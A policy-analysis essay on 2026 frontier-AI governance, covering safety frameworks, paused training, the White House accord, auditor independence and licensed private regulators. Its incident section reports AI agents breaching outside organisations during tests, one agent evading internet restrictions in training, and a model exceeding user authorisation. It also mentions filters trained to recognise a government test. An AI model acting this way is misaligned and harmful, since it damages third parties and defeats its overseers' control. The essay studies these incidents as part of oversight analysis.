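The latest comparable scoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. A panel graded nine companies. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-, the median was a D and two companies failed. Overall, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index uses different criteria from Stelling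 and colleagues, so comparing the two does not show whether frameworks have improved.

The index also graded companies on current harms and on "existential safety", their preparation for the most extreme risks. The median grade was C- for current harms and F for existential safety. This gives some support to the idea that voluntary effort works better against ordinary harms than against catastrophes. However, the panel could judge current harms partly by what had happened, but had to judge preparation for extreme risks by companies' plans.

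The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been unusually plain. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic had acknowledged in the original 2023 version that this could mean pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind.

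Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins instead with recommendations for the whole industry. It then provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with procedures for publishing the reports and having outsiders review them.

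The main reason for the change was competition. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, a company with weaker safeguards may develop the dangerous capability at about the same time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that many people still saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

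A reader replied under the same post on LessWrong, an online forum, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anthropic changed a rule that it had reserved the right to change, which is different from secretly breaking one. But the difference is small for someone who joined the company or opposed regulation because of the promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when pausing would hurt the company. The new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause in that situation. However, outsiders should learn more about the risks, since the company now has to report on them.

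Anthropic's reasoning also supports public regulation. If a law required every developer to stop at the same threshold, a careful company could stop without falling behind rivals covered by the law.

### Who found the breaches of 2026?

The frameworks faced a more practical test in 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside organisations' systems while developers were testing the agents.

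OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in, estimated in a report on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

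Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI reported that an agent had got round its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

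| Incident | Who made it public | When | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | 16 July, with full reports on 26 August | Contained the agents, brought in METR and paused some training |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic | 30 July | Halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
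| OpenAI agents probe US government websites, summer | OpenAI | By 25 September | Paused training of its latest models |
| OpenAI agent evades internet restrictions, 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | Stopped the training run, then widened the pause |

The delays ranged from days to at least three months. They don't prove that any company hid what it knew, because a company may take weeks to notice and understand a breach. The Hugging Face case is the most worrying because the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew that its own agents had carried it out, and a company can't follow its rules for responding to an incident until it knows that one has happened.

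The table also leaves out any breach that the victim did not notice and the developer did not disclose. Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of serious incidents become public.

All four incidents happened before or apart from an ordinary product launch, so if a framework had checked models only before release, its checks would have come too late. This supports the view of Brundage and colleagues that audits should also cover systems a company uses only internally.

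### Stopping without a legal order

No law required the pauses that followed. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September incident, it paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

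Rival releases come so close together that even a few weeks' pause puts a developer at a real disadvantage. The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of Anthropic's policy change, that no developer will ever pause while its rivals continue. They also happened faster than most regulators could have acted.

But the pauses came after the agents had done something wrong, and most came after the public knew about it. The companies also had reason to show that they could control themselves, because California was passing laws on AI verification and Congress was considering a federal bill. OpenAI decided how long each of its pauses would last and what it would cover. After the September incident, it said that it would resume training once it was confident of having additional safeguards, which it would also judge for itself.

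On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest danger level in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This is the closest example in the record to a framework working as intended, with a threshold leading to safeguards and then to a restricted release, although the account comes from OpenAI, which also wrote the rule.

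Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Giving up a flagship release is better evidence of restraint than a written commitment in a safety framework. However, businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Its restraint would be tested harder by a model that customers wanted but that was dangerous only to other people.

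### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The risks it should watch for include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways.
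- An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalty for ignoring it, and no agency to supervise it. The signatories did not agree on who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor should test, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. They also did not commit to publishing the results. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

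The accord repeats some of the mistakes of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable, and this one is neither. It improves on the earlier commitments by giving outsiders and directors a defined role in checking the company. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

CNA reported that officials added some dates when they met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

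None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, and CNA's report names no company that had already met one. The dates are still useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has publicly named an auditor. But there was no deadline for finishing an audit or fixing the problems it finds. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to check the company against.

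### Can outside evaluators do the job?

The accord will depend on a small group of evaluators who usually work under contract to the companies they examine. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful about what they say because they want the companies "to let us back in". Even an evaluator that took no money from a developer would face this problem, because it would need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

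Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares AI companies hiring their own evaluators to bond issuers shopping for credit ratings before 2008. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to let several groups examine their models with the same access as the developers' own safety staff. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to disclose conflicts of interest.

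Brundage and colleagues found that developers can now strongly influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for better audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5m towards a target of $13m, which would pay for 14 staff. That target is tiny compared with what the developers spend. AVERI's donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance alongside audits and could benefit if audits became common, and employees of leading AI companies.

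The table adds AVERI's recommendations to the four assurance levels described earlier:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test systems with limited access, relying heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
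| 3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, but could eventually support treaties between countries |

The levels would make claims about audits easier to compare. Under the accord, a company could hire an auditor for a level 1 check and truthfully announce that an independent expert had examined its controls. Few readers would realise that the expert had mostly relied on the company's own information. If the level were published, readers would at least know how much the auditor could verify.

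More demanding audits need skilled people as well as access. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation may require experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. He also fears that companies will do the minimum if they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. That is a drawback of compulsory audits, but companies can skip voluntary ones entirely.

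### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or done. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking.

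Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared the dismissals would discourage other employees from speaking openly, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

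OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It claimed its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. It also promised to embed outside assessors in the company and said it would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

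Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers cannot prove a negative. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee could break confidentiality rules while doing useful safety work. Whichever account is true, the dispute shows a weakness in voluntary access. OpenAI decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, investigates whether they have said too much, and can dismiss them. Employees who saw this happen may be more cautious with the next evaluator, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

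An evaluator with a legal or contractual right to particular records would depend less on employees' willingness to talk. Clear written rules about what staff may share would also protect both sides. Embedded assessors with such rights could help, but if OpenAI can end their contracts at will, they will be in much the same position as the evaluators Bauer-Kahan described.

### One careless company is enough

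An average score such as the 53% for the White House commitments is a reasonable measure for ordinary harms. If five of six chatbot companies protect children well, most children are better off than if none did. An average is a poor measure for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards.

If each of the accord's six signatories had a 90% chance of keeping a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 53% (0.9^6). Their decisions are linked, however, because Anthropic's policy now depends partly on what its competitors do. A rival's restraint would make it easier for the others to stop, but a single defection could give all of them a reason to continue. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, have not signed the accord.

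As with nuclear reactors, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the rules work, especially since most AI models may not have been capable of causing one until recently. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and no developer has yet had to give up a very profitable model that looked safe for a year because it could not build a safeguard its framework required. Nobody knows whether a developer would do so.

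Auditors could still learn a lot from cases where a framework has applied. They could compare the date of a worrying test result with the date managers approved a release, and check whether anyone changed the threshold in between and whether staff who objected got an answer. Most of these records are inside the companies, and the accord gives the public no right to see auditors' findings.

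## Could licensed private regulators govern the most advanced AI?

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and nobody licenses the auditor. To fix this, some writers would have the government license private regulators to oversee developers day to day, rather than set up an agency to regulate them directly. If that worked for the most advanced AI, there would be much less reason to reserve the regulation of catastrophic risks for public bodies.

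In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung made an early version of this argument that relied on AI companies themselves. She argued that governments were badly placed to lead while the rules for AI were still taking shape, because their laws treat technology as if it stood still, their power stops at the border, and their officials knew too little to judge where AI was heading. The companies had the expertise and already worked across borders. She expected them to act early out of self-interest, because bad regulation would cost them more later, customers and employees could punish them, and they need a functioning society to do business in. One of her precedents was the DNA synthesis industry, which began screening orders for malicious uses a couple of years before the US government made this its policy.

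Leung added that companies could not do everything, and that outside groups would often have to check whether companies kept their commitments. Later events have supported this caveat more than her main argument. Developers did write the first safety frameworks, but several later weakened their promises to pause. The newer proposals keep her points about expertise and speed but don't let developers judge their own compliance.

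### Why Ball starts with the frontier

Ball designed his scheme for what he calls the gravest harms, meaning physical injury and the loss of property through fraud, cyberattacks and the like. These harms include more than catastrophes. He leaves out algorithmic bias, although legislators could add it if they also protected certified companies from civil rights lawsuits.

Ball focuses on frontier developers because dangerous new capabilities are likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared. He expects the cost of using a given capability to fall by about 90% within a year, so many others will soon be able to do what only the leading developers can do now. There are also few frontier developers, so keeping track of them doesn't require a huge staff. He would certify the whole company, including its research practices and unreleased models, because developers change their models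 almost weekly.

Ball's case against giving this work to an agency is partly practical. He thinks overseeing AI will require using AI, and governments are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund even an agency that both parties support, whereas philanthropists are keen to pay for AI governance. Companies might share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. Ball does not consider hiring a particular weakness of government, since by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able staff.

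He also distrusts any single regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a powerful AI agency would give them all one place to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's advice. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He hopes competition among private regulators would reduce the problem, though not remove it.

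This is a good reason to keep a safety regulator's powers narrow, but a weaker reason to make the regulator private. A statute could limit a public agency to catastrophic risks, just as Ball would limit the commission that licenses his private regulators.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

Ball took much of his design from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. They start from two problems. Officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, which they call the technical deficit. When officials therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, people whom nobody elected decide how much risk the public should bear, which is the democratic deficit. Hadfield and Clark would leave the choice of goals to government and have private regulators work out how to achieve them:

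1. The government sets an outcome for a particular field. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another.
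4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. It might also build new tools, such as software that continually samples what an AI system does.
5. The government measures the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The market is meant to attract money and talent to inventing better ways to test and control AI. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but they could not win clients by offering less safety, because every licence holder has to achieve the same outcome. This requirement is the main protection against a race to the lowest standard. Regulators would also have an interest in reporting rivals that cheat, and the government could limit any one regulator's market share.

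The market for private regulation could be international. A regulator might hold licences in several countries, each of which sets its own targets, and a developer would choose a regulator licensed wherever it wanted to sell. A strict country could refuse to license a lax regulator. Poorer countries could rely on richer countries' checks, although Hadfield and Clark warn that governments as a whole might then spend too little on oversight.

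Clark and Hadfield do not recommend the scheme for every use of AI. Both had ties to companies it might cover. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was advising OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), a later version of the proposal, adds a government registry. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would confidentially tell the registry how it trained the model, which tests it ran and what dangers it knew about. The model would not have to pass any tests to be registered. But businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly take a model off the market by suspending its registration. Hadfield would also register AI agents, so that people who deal with an agent know whom to sue.

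Her closest existing example is FINRA, which can fine or expel brokerage firms. But FINRA has no competitors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules instead of measuring outcomes, so FINRA provides no evidence about what happens when regulators compete for clients.

### Ball's voluntary version

In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, and developers choose whether to join one. Each body publishes safety and security standards and audits its developers once a year. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, which means that people harmed when a user misuses its model cannot sue the developer in tort (for civil wrongs such as negligence).

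Ball defends this immunity by comparing AI to other technologies that everything else depends on. The victim of a telephone scam, for example, can't sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives people full human intelligence. He thinks nobody would stay in that business if the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence. He adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, and that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first AI safety standards.

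The telephone comparison is imperfect because a phone company does not listen to its customers' calls, while a developer that runs its own model can look for dangerous requests and refuse them. Ball himself wants developers to adopt this kind of monitoring as one of their safeguards.

The immunity does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one that broke consumer protection or civil rights laws. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during testing. It therefore would not have protected OpenAI or Anthropic from tort claims over the break-ins of 2026. Legislators could also weaken or remove the protection for large incidents, such as those causing more than $500m of property damage.

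Ball relies on a collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If the commission finds a private regulator negligent, it can revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator certified loses its immunity. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that also certifies careless ones.

A developer could not pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe, so society would lose little by granting immunity from those claims, and the developer would gain little. The main attraction would be protection from ordinary claims, such as those by fraud victims. In effect, these victims would give up their right to sue so that developers had a reason to accept precautions against much worse harms. If Leicht is right that lawsuits hardly worry the leading developers, the offer may not persuade them to join.

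### Fathom's independent verifiers

According to AI Frontiers, Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, turned Ball's approach into model legislation. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. In the general outline of its plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs), Fathom describes certification as voluntary. But its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, calls for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and a voluntary system for harm to people and property.

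| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes for catastrophic risks, no for other harms |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government sets the outcome | Each private body sets its own standard | The government sets the outcome |
| What does a developer gain? | It stays within the law | Immunity from tort claims over users' misuse | A trusted certificate and a stronger position in court |
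| What can the private body do to a client? | Fine it and impose requirements | Withdraw its certificate and immunity | Refuse to certify it |
| What discourages lax regulators? | The government measures results and can revoke licences | All of a regulator's clients lose immunity if it loses its licence | The government can revoke licences |

Fathom's proposal can give developers less legal protection than Ball's. Under an Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still try to prove otherwise. This keeps more of the pressure from lawsuits, but gives developers less reason to seek verification.

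None of these schemes has yet produced results for frontier AI. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, as Fathom (2026) announced. Connecticut's pilot will approve at most five IVOs.

### A developer changes regulator

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the next might help someone make a biological weapon. Its current regulator is strict, charging $20m a year and taking eight weeks to test a model. In the test, 150 volunteers attempt a harmless practice task with the model, and another 150 attempt it with only a search engine.

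A lax competitor charges $8m, takes three weeks and puts only 40 volunteers in each group. If releasing the model five weeks earlier is worth $18m, the developer gains $30m a year by switching.

Suppose the model raises the share of volunteers who complete the task from 10% to 25%. By the usual statistical standard, the strict regulator's test would detect the difference more than nine times out of ten, while the lax regulator's smaller test would miss it more than half the time. The lax regulator could therefore approve a dangerous model without lying or breaking its own rules.

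Hadfield and Clark's scheme lets the developer switch because both regulators have licences. What happens next depends on the harm. Suppose the government also sets a target of no more than 1,000 successful frauds a month committed with the developer's models. If the number rises from 800 to 1,600 after the switch, and victims report the crimes, officials could notice within a month or two and order the lax regulator to improve or lose its licence.

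For biological weapons, there were no attacks under the strict regulator and there are still none under the lax one, so officials would have to notice the weaker test itself. The strict regulator might complain, having just lost a client, but officials would need to know enough about testing to tell a serious warning from a competitor's grievance. Otherwise they might not learn of the problem until the licence came up for renewal. Under an early version of SB 813, private regulators would have reported annually and kept their status for three years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. They would also have audited their own independence from the industry.

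Hadfield's registry could give an earlier warning. The developer would have to disclose its tests before release, so an official could see that the number of volunteers had dropped from 300 to 80. The registry would be less useful for dangers that arise before release. Hugging Face reported the attack on its own systems, but Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's break-ins if the companies had kept quiet.

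Under Ball's scheme, the government might take longer to notice even the extra fraud. It might have no target to compare the figures with, although Ball suggests legislators could add targets once they have more data. To revoke the licence, the commission would have to show that the regulator was negligent, which is harder than showing that fraud had increased. Immunity would also discourage lawsuits that might reveal what the developer knew.

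The collective penalty might still deter the developer from switching. Suppose immunity is worth $200m a year, and a developer whose regulator loses its licence would need a year to get certified elsewhere. The developer would give up the $30m gain only if it thought the annual chance of revocation was above 15%. The chance could plausibly be that high if the commission inspects regulators and punishes weak testing. But if the commission acts only after a disaster, and the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1%, the expected penalty is $200,000 a year.

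The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If the lax regulator certified three of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would remove immunity from all three at once, including any that had behaved well. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and means it for serious misconduct. But a regulator that runs a slightly inadequate test every year may never do anything that looks serious enough to justify revocation.

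In Ball's scheme, the developer can also leave and face ordinary liability in court. He sees this as a useful market test of whether certification is better than liability. But, as with any voluntary safe harbour, the freedom to leave limits how strict a private body can be.

### Targets for harms that have never happened

Hadfield's example of an outcome for biological risk is that a model must not make terrorist groups or other non-state actors more likely to be able to develop a weapon than they would be with existing non-AI tools. This is a sensible goal, but nobody can observe whether a developer has achieved it. Unlike an accident rate for cars, which records what has already happened, it depends on a prediction about what people might do with a model.

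The main protection in Hadfield and Clark's scheme is that the government measures how much safety private regulators provide, so they can't compete by offering less. That protection weakens where the government can't measure safety, because a regulator can then cut it without anyone noticing.

Officials could use more measurable targets instead. They might ask a team to send a certified model 1,000 disguised dangerous requests, and require the developer's filters to block at least 990. This would expose a regulator that approved weak filters. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where the government would check a private regulator's work by trying to break into the software. But someone must still work out which requests are dangerous, how an attacker might disguise them, and whether the answers to ten of them would be enough to help someone build a weapon. A developer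 could also train its filters to recognise the government's test, and they might still miss other attacks.

The government could also specify the test more closely. Requiring at least 150 volunteers in each group, for example, would stop the lax regulator from using 40. But every requirement takes a decision away from the private regulators and leaves less room for the experiments that are supposed to justify having a market.

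Hadfield expects a market to attract the investment needed to create the missing tests. That could happen, but in the early years the government would have to choose among regulators before it could reliably tell which were any good. A regulator that invented an expensive test that worked might lose clients to one with a cheap test that only looked convincing.

### Would verifiers compete on safety?

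Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks private regulators would mostly compete on speed and cost. A verifier that does more than the government's minimum would have higher expenses and slower approvals, so developers would go elsewhere. The developers' customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building, but a company that buys an AI system bears only part of the harm the system might do to others.

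Scholl also doubts that penalties would arrive soon enough or be large enough. Besides the credit rating agencies, he cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, who faced a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, did lose its clients after Enron's fraud. But Scholl says governments have since chosen not to destroy other large accounting firms because so few remain. Governments could spare AI verifiers for the same reason.

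According to Scholl, Freedman defends independent verifiers on the grounds that they can "insulate the facts" about an AI system from the political decision about what to do. Scholl replies that the facts about vaccines, which are safe, have not kept them out of politics. This is a fair warning about public opinion, but a verifier's findings could still matter in court. A draft federal bill that Fathom supports would have verifiers report serious problems to attorneys general, who could ask a judge to stop a dangerous deployment. The larger difficulty is that the verifier's facts may be wrong.

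Hadfield's answer to the incentive problem is that a verifier would lose all its business if the government revoked its licence. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, because they would have more money for experts and would not depend on politicians for their budgets. But the threat of revocation matters only if officials can detect poor work, and losing a client is more certain and happens sooner than losing a licence.

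The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would not be enough to support competing regulators. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income. A regulator with 100 clients could afford to fail a few. Limiting each regulator's market share would prevent a monopoly, but it would also stop regulators from taking on enough clients to depend less on each one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would respond to the risk of too few verifiers by having its audit office monitor the market's capacity, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

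One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Under a plan described by Tech Policy Press, an independent fund would select and pay the assessors. Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would end the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could compete in other ways. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment could not choose their plants, but they could earn more by reporting accurately. A fund could pay a bonus to verifiers who find flaws that others missed. Rewarding a verifier for correctly judging that a model is safe would be harder, because no repeat measurement can confirm that judgment.

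Fathom partly concedes the point, saying a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several. For catastrophic risks, a single well-funded body that developers can't replace might be safer than several that need their business, but it would bring back Ball's worry about giving one regulator too much power.

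### How much would the government still need to know?

Hadfield writes that the integrity of her model "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" the private regulators effectively. She believes this would take different, or perhaps less, technical ability than regulating developers directly. Officials would not have to invent tests or run all of them, and they could demand data as a condition of the licence. They would also have fewer organisations to oversee, which in Hadfield and Clark's example means five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

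That saving applies to hiring software or medical devices, but it mostly disappears for the most advanced AI. If there are only six leading developers, overseeing five regulators is hardly easier than overseeing the developers directly, and the government has to understand both groups. If, as Ball argues, a few companies are easy to keep track of, direct public regulation is also more practical.

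Private regulators would still save the government some work. In the example, they would recruit the volunteers, run the trials and keep improving the methods. But the government would need staff who understood why 40 volunteers were too few and could repeat some of the tests to check the results. It would also need access to the models. With both, it could do much of the regulating itself, though perhaps more slowly.

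The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. If two verifiers disagreed about a model's risk, the secretary would need advisers who could judge the evidence within days.

Underfunding is a problem for every version. Hadfield and Clark blame inadequate public oversight for the failures of the rating agencies and of Boeing's certification. Ball expects Congress to underfund an AI regulator, but the same Congress would have to fund the commission that licenses the private regulators he proposes. A small commission would cost less than a full agency, and fees from developers could cover part of the bill. But if the commission cannot afford its own testers, it will have to rely on the private regulators' claims about how safe the models are.

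## When should binding public rules arrive?

A government has to decide when to start regulating the most advanced AI, whether it does so itself or licenses others to do it. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. Changing the design of cars was easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is hard.

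*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds that bad rules can too.

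Law also tends to lag behind technology even when officials know what they want, a lag scholars call the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research showing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

Governments know much more about some AI risks than others. Bengio and colleagues now report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity weaknesses, while evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. (They used research published before December 2025, so they could not consider the break-ins of 2026.) Based on knowledge alone, governments would regulate present harms first and catastrophic risks later, which is the reverse of the proposed split. The argument for early rules on catastrophic risks therefore has to rest on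 how much a government could lose by waiting.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a government can regulate a possible AI danger now or wait two years for better evidence. A rule now costs $10bn and prevents the loss. If the government waits, it adopts a rule only if the danger proves to be real, and what it has learned lets it write a better one that costs $5bn. The expected cost of waiting is

*p* × *q* × *L* + *p* × $5bn

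Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *q* is the chance that it strikes during the wait if it is real, and *L* is the loss. If *p* is 10%, *q* is 20% and *L* is $50bn, waiting costs $1.5bn, far less than the $10bn rule. If *L* is instead $1 trillion, waiting costs $20.5bn, so the government should act now, even though there is a 90% chance that the danger does not exist. The two choices cost the same when *L* is $475bn.

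This calculation assumes that the early rule works perfectly, that two years of research settle whether the danger is real, and that the later rule works as well as the early one. It also assumes that the government keeps the early rule, and pays its full cost, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the early rule prevented only half of the expected loss during those two years, the break-even point would double to $950bn. Such a shortfall is a serious possibility, given Hadfield's warning that the necessary safety tests do not exist yet.

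The result also depends heavily on *p*, the chance that the danger is real, which nobody can measure. If *p* were 1% instead of 10%, the loss would have to reach about $5 trillion for acting now to be cheaper. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about when to regulate if one thinks the danger is ten times more likely to be real.

Suppose officials start work on a law only after the two years of research, and need another two years to write it, pass it and bring it into force. If the danger is equally likely to strike in each two-year period, the chance of escaping it falls from 80% to 64%, so *q* rises from 20% to 36%. Waiting then costs $36.5bn when the loss is $1 trillion, and the break-even point falls to about $264bn.

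That comparison assumes the early rule is ready to take effect. If officials have not drafted it either, acting now also leaves two years without protection, and the break-even point rises to about $594bn. In that case, the government can do better by drafting the law while researchers gather evidence. The law would be ready just as soon as if the government had already committed to it, and legislators could still drop it if the danger proved imaginary.

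### Harms that are already happening

For a harm that is already occurring, *p* is 1, so legislators don't need to wait to find out whether the problem is real. Waiting can still show them how to write a better rule.

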